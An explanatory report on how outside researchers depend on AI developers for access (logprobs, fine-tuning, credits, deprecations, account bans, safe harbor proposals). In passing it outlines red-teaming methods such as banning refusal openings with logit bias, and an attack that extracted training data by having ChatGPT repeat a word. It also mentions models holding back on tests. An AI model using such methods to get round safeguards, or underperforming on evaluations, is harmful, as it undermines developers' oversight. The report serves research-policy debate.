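# How outside researchers' access to frontier AI models depends on developers' goodwill

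## What outside researchers receive from AI developers, and on what terms

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. They mostly keep those models on their own servers and sell access to them. Researchers at universities, non-profit groups and government institutes study the models from outside to find out whether they are dangerous, dishonest or easy to misuse. How much they can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. Some access is available to any paying customer, and some is arranged privately with chosen testers. Researchers can insist on very little of it. Goodwill here means a developer's willingness to give access that no law or contract requires.

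### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

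A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might respond to a request for help with a burglary by giving "Sorry" a logit of 2, "Well" a logit of 1 and "Sure" a logit of 0. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, are roughly −0.4, −1.4 and −2.4. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits, so someone who sees all the logprobs knows the logits except for an unknown constant added to all of them.

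An API is the interface through which outside programs send prompts to a model and receive its output. It always returns text. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its APIs, describes two settings that offer more. One returns the logprob of each token the model produced, and the other, logit bias, adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the customer picks before the model samples. A bias of +2 on "Sure" would raise its probability from 9% to 42%, and −100 on "Sorry" would in effect ban the word. Customers can also request the most likely alternatives at each position, up to 20 of them according to *openai responses options*, a file of third-party code that cites OpenAI's documentation. The API does not expose the weights, which are the numbers set by training, or the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes before the logits.

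### What each kind of access is good for

Researchers can learn a fair amount from prompting alone. They use it to look for jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent) and to measure how often a model refuses, flatters or gets things wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access and describe its limits. Testers can't try every possible input, so their results depend heavily on how good their prompts are. If they have only the released product, its filters can also hide what the model is able to do, and rate limits can keep samples too small for statistics.

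Log-probabilities (logprobs) reduce the number of samples a researcher needs. If a model would open its reply to a dangerous request with a compliant word once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who only reads text needs tens of thousands of runs to estimate that rate, while one who can see that word's logprob can get it from a single reply. Charnock and colleagues say more generally that logprobs let evaluators estimate a model's performance directly instead of inferring it from samples. Logprobs can also be used to detect lies, since the probabilities a model gave its words can carry information that the finished sentence lacks. Logit bias lets a researcher ban the usual opening of a refusal and see what the model writes instead. Without these settings, the same studies need far more queries, and the rarest behaviours become impractical to study.

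OpenAI's support for logprobs has become patchy. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview, the company's first such model, in 2024. Users in a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted an error message to the same effect. Yet some of them got logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and others got a server error when they requested more than one alternative per position. The person who opened the thread couldn't tell whether OpenAI had dropped the feature or broken it. EvoLink, a company that offers access to OpenAI's models through its own endpoint, lists logprobs among the parameters removed for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, though that list doesn't come from OpenAI.

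A fine-tuning API is a service that trains a developer's model further on a customer's data without handing over the weights. Safety researchers want it mainly to estimate the worst a model could do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may or may not be able to, and a little extra training can show which. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's capabilities. It also lets researchers study how training changes behaviour, such as whether harmless-looking data can make a model refuse less often. Once a developer stops selling fine-tuning, customers can no longer abuse it, which removes part of the reason to study that danger. Researchers still need worst-case estimates, because a thief who copied the weights could train them however he liked. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as not supported.

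Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning in text, before they answer. A developer can show this reasoning raw, which means in full, or as a summary written by another model. Raw reasoning helps a tester see whether a model failed at a task or held back, and it can reveal dangerous plans that don't appear in the answer. A summary may leave out the sentence that would have shown this. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its API but offers optional summaries. It also removes stored reasoning from a conversation in some cases, such as when the customer switches to a different family of models. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

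In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model that the developer has not released. Only this kind of outside testing can inform the decision whether to release the model, and testers are short of time above all. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that testers with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find the obvious faults, but have little chance to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed. In a newer arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with some of the access its employees have.

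Researcher access programs give approved applicants credits, seats or special permissions. Credits matter most for high-volume work, such as running thousands of slight variations of the same prompts to look for bias. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) compared ten access programs for academics, six of them run by frontier labs, and found that six of the ten did not state how long access lasts.

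Some research needs more access than this. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, often requires the model's weights. Outsiders therefore do much of this research on models whose weights are public. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) judged that the APIs available at the time lacked the depth and flexibility for many research and evaluation tasks. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) observes that researchers also benefit from studying earlier versions of models, which developers often make unavailable. When OpenAI shut down its March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026, outside researchers could no longer rerun experiments on it through the standard API.

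How much researchers lose with each reduction in access depends on what they are studying. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the audited model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than depth of access. For catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, depth of access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, deeper access helped up to a point, but not always on kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on. The first two tests used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for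 frontier models.

### Why developers can take it back

Most independent researchers use AI models as customers, under terms of service that the developer writes. In a 2024 post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited tests that show where a model's safeguards fail. The companies enforced these terms unevenly. They could suspend an account, often with little explanation and no formal way to appeal, so a researcher who used the same account for other projects had reason to avoid tests that might get it suspended. The group proposed a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. One of those rules is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw privately and giving it time to respond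 before publishing.

Testers with deeper access usually work under a private agreement whose scope the developer sets. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

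The law does little to secure outside researchers' access, and companies often undertake outside assessments that no statute requires. The EU's Code calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't settle what that means in practice. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report narrowly defined "critical safety incidents" but gives researchers no right to test anything. Ordinary customers can count on something like the notice periods in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models and features. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and perhaps two weeks for a preview model, or less if safety or compliance concerns require it. The list sets no minimum notice for retiring a feature such as logprobs.

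### Access as a shared resource

If many researchers rely on the same feature, and a developer can close it to all of them because of what one did, the feature starts to look like a common pasture. In the textbook story, each herder gains by adding a cow, but the damage to the grass falls on everyone, and the pasture ends up bare. The parallel claim is that a researcher who publishes a spectacular attack gets the credit, while the whole field bears the risk of a narrowing, meaning a change that removes or restricts access for researchers who had no part in what prompted it.

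Suppose a feature is worth v to each of 200 researchers, and one of them has a finding that, if published, has a 5% chance of getting the feature closed. Her own expected loss from publishing is 0.05v, while the expected loss to the whole group is 10v. If the paper is worth v to her, she still gains on average from publishing, but her colleagues' combined expected loss is much larger than her gain.

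That calculation leaves out the benefit to other people. An extra cow feeds only its owner, but a published attack warns customers, rival developers and the public about a weakness that someone malicious might already be using. If that warning is worth more than 10v, she should publish, and her colleagues should welcome it. The case for restraint also depends more on the 5% than on anything else, and that figure is invented. Nobody has measured how likely a given finding is to lead a developer to close a feature.

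Unlike grazing a shared pasture, using logprobs doesn't deplete them. Researchers lose them only when a developer restricts access, and the developer usually had other options, such as banning one account, fixing the specific vulnerability, or closing the feature to the public while exempting vetted researchers. When a developer restricts access after an attack, the researcher may have prompted the decision, but the developer chose how broad to make the restriction.

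The owner may also have wanted to restrict access regardless of what researchers did. Goyal and colleagues list what outsiders can do with only API access: infer characteristics of the model, extract training data, distill the model, and jailbreak it. Competitors and criminals have as much interest in these as academics do, and restraint among researchers would not stop them. Other reasons for ending access are unrelated to attacks. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire a group of older models, which fewer customers were using, saying this would improve reliability and simplify the choice of model for developers who build on its models.

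### Six questions for each case

To compare one episode with another, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What was open before, and to whom?
2. What happened? It might be an attack, a leak, bad publicity, copying by a competitor or an accident.
3. What did the developer change afterwards?
4. Who lost access, and did they have any part in the incident?
5. Did the developer give the incident as its reason?
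6. Did access return, and on what conditions?

The fifth question needs the most care, because a change that follows an incident may have had another cause. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is an example. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed it to organizations that had never used it. On July 2 it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. Researchers had already published several attacks on fine-tuning services, which may have prompted the closure. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum thread about the announcement, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. OpenAI gives no reason on the page that lists the dates, so either, both or neither of these explanations could be right.

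Developers also constantly change what they make available. In a single notice in April 2026, OpenAI listed more than two dozen model versions for retirement. A researcher who publishes an attack in almost any month will see some form of access end in the months that follow.

Better evidence that a published method led a developer to close a feature would be a change that blocks that method and little else, or a second developer that had the same feature, suffered no incident and kept it. A statement from the developer is stronger still, though a company with several reasons for closing a feature will tend to announce the one that sounds best, such as safety rather than cost.

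## Codex in 2023 and the researcher access programs

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told customers that it would shut down its Codex models three days later. Codex was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code. The company had offered it since 2021 as a free test version with tight usage limits. Because nobody had attacked Codex, leaked it or embarrassed OpenAI with it, the shutdown is a useful comparison for cases in which a researcher's actions came before the loss of access.

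A customer pasted OpenAI's email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The reason OpenAI gave was that its newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding. It encouraged everyone to move to one of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and said the change would let it invest more in its latest models. OpenAI's list of retired models gives the same two dates and the same four models, which confirms that customers got three days' notice. Money may also have mattered. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) attributed the decision partly to Codex having spent more than a year in a test phase that earned OpenAI nothing.

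Researchers used Codex for much more than code. One, posting as jkronand (2023), was writing a tutorial on recent prompting methods and how they combine to raise scores on a set of school mathematics problems. He said all the papers in that field over the past year or so had used code-davinci-002, one of the four models, and that their results would now be much harder to reproduce.

The best-known count of the papers affected comes from *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023). They searched a large archive of computer science preprints for abstracts that mentioned Codex and found 96 papers written after August 2021. They call this a likely undercount because it omits papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. The search would also miss a paper that used code-davinci-002 without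 mentioning Codex in its abstract, and it could include papers that discussed Codex without running it. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that "hundreds" of papers would become irreproducible, but about a hundred is the safer figure because their search doesn't establish the larger one.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that a failed replication is hard to interpret without the original model. Suppose a paper reports that a prompting method raises Codex's score from 60% to 75%, and a second team tries the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo and sees no gain. Without access to Codex, the second team can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the method works on Codex but not on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that researchers use models with public weights, such as BLOOM, because no company can switch those off, though they called the wider question of releasing weights complex.

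They also warned that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, which would leave research on GPT-4 no better off. This proved too pessimistic, as the first fixed version of GPT-4 stayed available until March 2026, although from January 2024 OpenAI let only existing users keep using it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was also a poor substitute for Codex in research. A forum user pointed out that it accepted about half as much text at a time. It worked only through OpenAI's newer chat interface, and OpenAI was still promising to add logprobs to that interface in its July 2023 post *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI also classed code-davinci-002 as a base model, meaning one trained to continue text but without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Researchers studying the effects of that later training need a base model for comparison.

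### OpenAI's exception for researchers

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly reversed the decision. "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," he wrote, and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI spokesperson, who defended the original decision by pointing out that Codex, unlike the company's widely available models, had been free and in a limited test from the start.

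Researchers now had to apply through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many it would approve. OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time", without saying how long.

Code-davinci-002 was still available more than two months after its supposed shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on June 2. In July, OpenAI listed it among the models it would retire on January 4, 2024. If the researchers' access lasted until then, the reversal extended it by a little over nine months. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, let customers who had already set up the model keep it until mid-2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

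OpenAI was retiring Codex because it was an old product, so researchers could not have prevented this by showing restraint. But the company found that it could withdraw a model from the public and keep it available to approved researchers, and it arranged this in days. The exception was easy to make because Codex was old and nobody was arguing that it was dangerous. A developer worried about misuse would have to check applicants far more carefully.

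In its current policy, OpenAI promises longer notice, at least three months for specialized models such as its newer Codex models.

### What the credit programs offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free API credits. The main terms, as the companies published them in 2026, are these:

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program |
|---|---|---|
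| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Who can apply | People affiliated with a university or other research organization, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Decisions | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Models | Any publicly available model | The standard public models |
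| Tests the terms forbid | No exemption | No exemption, but two separate routes |
| Retired models | Not included | By separate request, at the normal price |

A $1,000 grant is enough for some studies and far too little for others. The first GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 22,000 exchanges with 500 tokens each way, and a behavior that appears once in 10,000 replies would turn up about twice. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for davinci-002, a much weaker model, so the same grant buys half a million of these exchanges.

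Applicants who just miss OpenAI's March review must wait until June, and credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them. To prevent fraud, OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine. It says it especially wants to fund people with little money of their own.

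Anthropic's program began more informally. The company had given selected researchers access since 2022, before it began selling Claude, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In 2024 it still asked alignment researchers to email a few sentences about their plans and promised to contact them within a few business days, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* Anthropic revised the program that July. By March 2026 it was receiving thousands of applications a month, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and it no longer replied to people it turned down.

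Neither program gives researchers permission to break the usage rules, which is the largest omission for someone testing safeguards. OpenAI tells researchers who lose their accounts to appeal if they think the company made a mistake. Anthropic says it will enforce its rules on participants as it does on anyone else, but it offers two alternatives. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and if the company agrees, it labels the account. This favors people who know someone at the company. Others can apply to a bug bounty program, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the safe harbor, argue that programs like these can't replace independent access.

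The credits don't give researchers deeper access to the models either. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a few testing partners and excludes fine-tuning from its program. OpenAI invites proposals on how its models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can identify the concepts inside them. But it offers only credits for its public models, and its API exposes neither weights nor activations. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, a second description of the same program, doesn't mention this kind of interpretability research.

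Neither program's description mentions base models. OpenAI sold two, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to replace the GPT-3 base models it retired in January 2024. It scheduled both to shut down on September 28, 2026, and recommends replacing them with small versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are instruction-following models.

Anthropic has done more to keep old models available. Its *Model deprecations* concedes that retiring a model cuts researchers off from ongoing and comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again "at some point". When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its chat product and, on request, through the API. Anthropic had earlier planned to route researchers through its External Researcher Access Program. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference*, a 2025 post on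 the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers asked what purpose the extra paperwork served. The post concludes that running an old model on a small scale was a real operational problem for Anthropic, but one with other solutions. OpenAI says only that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team.

### Free seats for scientists

The largest recent offers are for scientists who use AI in their work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free ChatGPT accounts for 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each researcher can invite up to four collaborators. The program started with 10,000 people in science, mathematics and engineering at selected institutions, as Chakraborty (2026) reported in *CDO Magazine*. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups.

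These seats help a chemist far more than someone who studies language models. An account on a chat product gives no control over settings such as logit bias. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the offer doesn't address a central request from people who study AI itself, access to the weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that keeping weights private helps prevent misuse.

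OpenAI is also willing to relax its safeguards for biologists it has vetted. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of OpenAI's services, offered to selected institutions because the ordinary safeguards get in the way of some useful research. Applicants need a service agreement with OpenAI, and the company reviews their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's published research program doesn't extend this exception to people who want to test the safeguards themselves.

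### Lavinda's study of ten programs

Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, wanted to know what happens after researchers are granted access but before they can use it. On September 19, 2026, she saved the public terms of 15 programs and kept 10 that were open to applications and named academic or nonprofit researchers. Six belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, three came from universities or a university consortium, and one was a US government program that allocates computing power.

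Lavinda drew up ten questions about each program, such as who is eligible and how long access lasts. The questions were then answered from the saved documents in two separate passes, each with an AI model's help and without access to the other's answers. She had expected to find many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, but both passes found only three across all ten programs, and she reports that her hypothesis failed.

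Nine of the ten programs stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. Three of those six were company programs: OpenAI's free academic seats, Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's credits for scientific projects. A company that has named no end date can close such a program at any time without breaking a promise.

Seven of the ten programs reported no measure of whether people used what they received, and five of those seven were run by companies. OpenAI's academic seats are not among the seven only because the company published figures on how scientists in general use ChatGPT. If a developer quietly approved fewer people, or if half the accounts went unused, outsiders would have trouble finding out.

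One headline result needs more caution. Lavinda reports that eight or nine of the ten programs, depending on the pass, did not establish a clear path from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution. The passes marked nearly all of these cases "possible" or "unclear". Only one pass confirmed a mismatch, for a single program, Anthropic's seats for scientists. The two passes agreed on this question for just five of the ten programs, when chance would have produced about three matches. They agreed completely on whether a program stated its duration, so that finding is much firmer, although two model-assisted passes may share mistakes that two human readers would not.

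The second half of the study follows one award at one US university. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace and wanted supervised students to use it with public scientific data. University policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one. She sent a request and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had given her a decision, asked for documents or told her who would decide, and she still had no reply when she published.

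She was both the awardee and the investigator, and the start date comes from her own account. A single case also can't show how often this happens, and 18 days is a short wait by the standards of many universities. Still, the case shows how researchers can lose access without the developer's involvement. The company could count 25 seats as given while her students had no clearance to use them.

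## Account bans after embarrassing findings, and the safe harbor proposal

Researchers who test a model's safeguards as ordinary customers often break the developer's terms of service, and the credit programs don't exempt them. Some have lost their accounts for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that four companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot maker Inflection and the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney had suspended the most accounts.

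The paper's 23 authors withheld the details of most of these cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many there were or what led to them. Their evidence on deterrence comes from informal conversations with one another and with colleagues. Some researchers held off on a type of test until somebody else had tried it and seen what happened. Others chose milder topics, or shared a finding only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish. The authors admit that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out anyone who avoided this research altogether because of the rules.

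Three incidents from the winter of 2023–24 are public enough to examine.

### Midjourney and Reid Southen

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023, he found that a new version of Midjourney would generate close copies of film images, including a well-known still from *Joker*. According to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day.

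Marcus and Southen then investigated together for two weeks and published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* in January 2024. They reported hundreds of recognizable characters from films and games, many of which appeared when the prompt named neither the film nor the character. The word "screencap" alone produced images that closely resembled film frames. Southen kept opening new accounts, and Midjourney kept banning them without refunding his subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues add that the costs of such suspensions quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

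Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently also changed its terms for every customer. The new wording forbade people to use the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen thought this could discourage or even rule out tests like theirs. The change may have had another purpose, since artists were already suing Midjourney, which gave it good reason to blame users for infringement whether or not anyone was testing the service.

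The account of the bans comes from Southen and his co-author, who had an obvious grievance, but the speed of the first ban supports it. The bans hurt only Southen. The new terms took no features away from other users, but they gave Midjourney written grounds to ban anyone who repeated his tests. Longpre and colleagues read the license for Meta's Llama 2 as also ending a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

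### OpenAI and The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of training chatbots on millions of its articles without permission. Its complaint included examples of the chatbots reproducing articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024) quotes the company's claim that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person had used deceptive prompts that broke its terms and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper's side replied that the supposed hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024).

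Longpre and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that researchers face a real legal risk. They write that OpenAI tried to get the lawsuit dismissed by alleging hacking. This goes further than Reuters' account, in which OpenAI challenged only parts of the lawsuit and did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Reuters also mentions no suspended account or new rule for other customers. OpenAI was arguing in court against an opponent that was collecting evidence for its own claim.

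That argument could still worry academics, because a researcher measuring how much text a model has memorized would use much the same prompts, and OpenAI might describe those prompts to a judge as hacking. If it takes tens of thousands of tries to get an article out of ChatGPT, ordinary users will rarely see one, which supports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot is no substitute for a newspaper. But even one success shows that the model can reproduce the article.

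### Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever

In late 2023, a team made up mostly of Google DeepMind employees and university researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. The chatbot did so for a while, then began to print unrelated text. Some of this text came straight from its training data, including names and contact details of private individuals. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report that the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as it did when behaving normally. They conclude that the training meant to make a chatbot well behaved doesn't remove what the model has memorized.

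The team had followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. They told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing, according to *OpenAI Says You're Not Allowed To Ask ChatGPT To Repeat Words Endlessly*.

Days after the paper appeared, users noticed that ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* quotes a warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", but adds that the terms didn't explicitly prohibit it. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*, notes that OpenAI had last updated its rules in March, months before the team reported the flaw. The block was also inconsistent.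 Chakravarti asked for the word "dog" 505 times and got an error message, while another outlet's testers never triggered the warning.

This restriction applied to all ChatGPT users and targeted a type of prompt instead of a person. The paper very probably caused it, since the restriction blocked little besides the published method. Blocking a prompt doesn't delete the memorized text. Most users lost nothing of value, but outside researchers who wanted to check the result now had a harder time finding out whether the text was still there. OpenAI used warnings again in 2024, against users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning.

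### What the safe harbor would protect

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary promises from AI companies, a legal safe harbor that would protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one that would protect them from account suspensions. Both would cover tests for any output that the company's rules forbid, such as hate speech or copied images, and for ordinary security holes, such as unauthorized access to an account.

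Researchers want the legal promise because of two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. Courts might well decide that neither law applies to an unusual prompt, but a graduate student can't afford the lawsuit it would take to settle the question.

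To keep the protection, a researcher would have to follow a coordinated disclosure policy, which would typically include rules for protecting private data. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved for themselves. A company cannot waive criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so the proposal asked governments for separate guidance. It cited the US Department of Justice's 2022 announcement that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

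The technical safe harbor is harder to design because someone has to decide which accounts belong to researchers. Longpre and colleagues prefer to give that job to universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing power and other resources with scientists. Each institution would receive its own API keys, choose its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse traced to its keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary between Meta and academics who wanted to study Facebook data. A company that refused to share the decision could instead publish its criteria, reply to applicants by a deadline and let an independent reviewer hear appeals.

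The authors also sketch how registration and appeals might work together:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers a name, API key, institution, topic and timeline, and lists the sensitive subjects that will break the usage policy.
2. If the company's monitoring system flags an account, staff look for it in the register. They can suspend an account that isn't there.
3. For a registered account, they check that the institution is a recognized one, that the violations fit the plan and that the researcher has kept to the disclosure rules.
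4. If they still have doubts, they can suspend the account and contact the researcher's institution or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a set time such as 30 days.

An appeals process alone does not guarantee researchers' access. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of one at only three of the seven companies they examined, and Midjourney was among the three.

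The group published an open letter alongside the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reproduces its requests for a legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications. The signatories wanted independent reviewers partly so that companies could not choose their own evaluators. More than 350 people signed, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The signatures are evidence that many people in the field wanted these protections, but not that companies could offer them safely, which was the developers' main concern.

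### Telling researchers from impostors

A criminal who wants help breaking into a computer can claim to be testing the model, and his prompts may look exactly like a researcher's, so developers write broad prohibitions. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling criminals from researchers is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbor, but they think it can be solved.

Part of their answer is that a company can judge conduct afterward. The safe harbor would protect only people who had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so an impostor would not qualify and the company could still act against him.

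Protecting only researchers who follow the disclosure rules works well for lawsuits, because the company can still sue everyone else and a court has time to work out who did what. It works much less well for account suspensions. Suppose a man poses as a researcher, gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and reports nothing. The company can ban him for breaking the disclosure rules, but he still has the explanation. A later penalty deters only people who have something to lose and whom the company can find. To keep dangerous output from someone, the company has to decide whether to suspend him while he is still using the model.

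Advance registration deters false claims of research better than letting users appeal after they are flagged. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company flags 1,000 accounts in a month for attempted jailbreaks, and 20 belong to researchers. If users could get their accounts back just by claiming to do research, the other 980 would have an incentive to lie. With a register, staff only need to check the accounts against a list, and an impostor would have had to fool a university beforehand. Some might manage that, or steal a researcher's key, so a developer could reasonably keep its strictest filters on for the most dangerous subjects, even for registered users.

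Registration puts people without an institution at a disadvantage. Southen, whose case is the best documented in the paper, was an artist working on his own, and he would have failed the affiliation check unless an organization had vouched for him. He also posted the copied images the same day he noticed them, so a rule requiring advance notice would have excluded him too.

It isn't obvious that Southen should have given Midjourney notice before publishing. Disclosure rules borrowed from computer security fit findings that endanger users better than findings that embarrass the company. Advance notice lets a developer fix a jailbreak before criminals learn about it, but it also lets a developer hide evidence that it copied other people's work. Marcus and Southen fully expected Midjourney to block the "screencap" prompt as soon as they published.

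A safe harbor also protects researchers but not the features they use. Nasr and colleagues did what a disclosure policy would have required, and OpenAI still restricted the prompt for everyone. A developer could keep both promises to every researcher and still remove log-probabilities or fine-tuning from its API at any time.

### The precedent of Facebook

Longpre and colleagues feared that AI companies would follow social media platforms, which had used their terms of service to limit research and avoid bad publicity. They thought AI companies had even more control. Anyone can read the public posts on many social networks, but a chatbot's replies go only to the user who asked, and that user usually needs an account.

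Facebook had already restricted access for a whole field of researchers after one misuse of data. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had collected the data through a personality quiz app when Facebook's API still let apps gather information about the friends of anyone who installed them. Facebook had shut off most of that friend data by 2015. In April 2018 it restricted its APIs much further, saying it wanted to protect users' information. Academics with no connection to Kogan or the firm lost much of the API access they had used to study public pages and groups. A new partnership called Social Science One offered approved scholars selected data instead, but its main dataset arrived only in 2020.

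### What companies and regulators did next

In January 2024, after reading an unpublished draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors welcomed this but found it unclear which activities it covered. Cohere, a Canadian developer, already allowed people to attack its models on purpose as long as they reported the results, but the authors noted in their Knight First Amendment Institute post that the company made no explicit legal promise.

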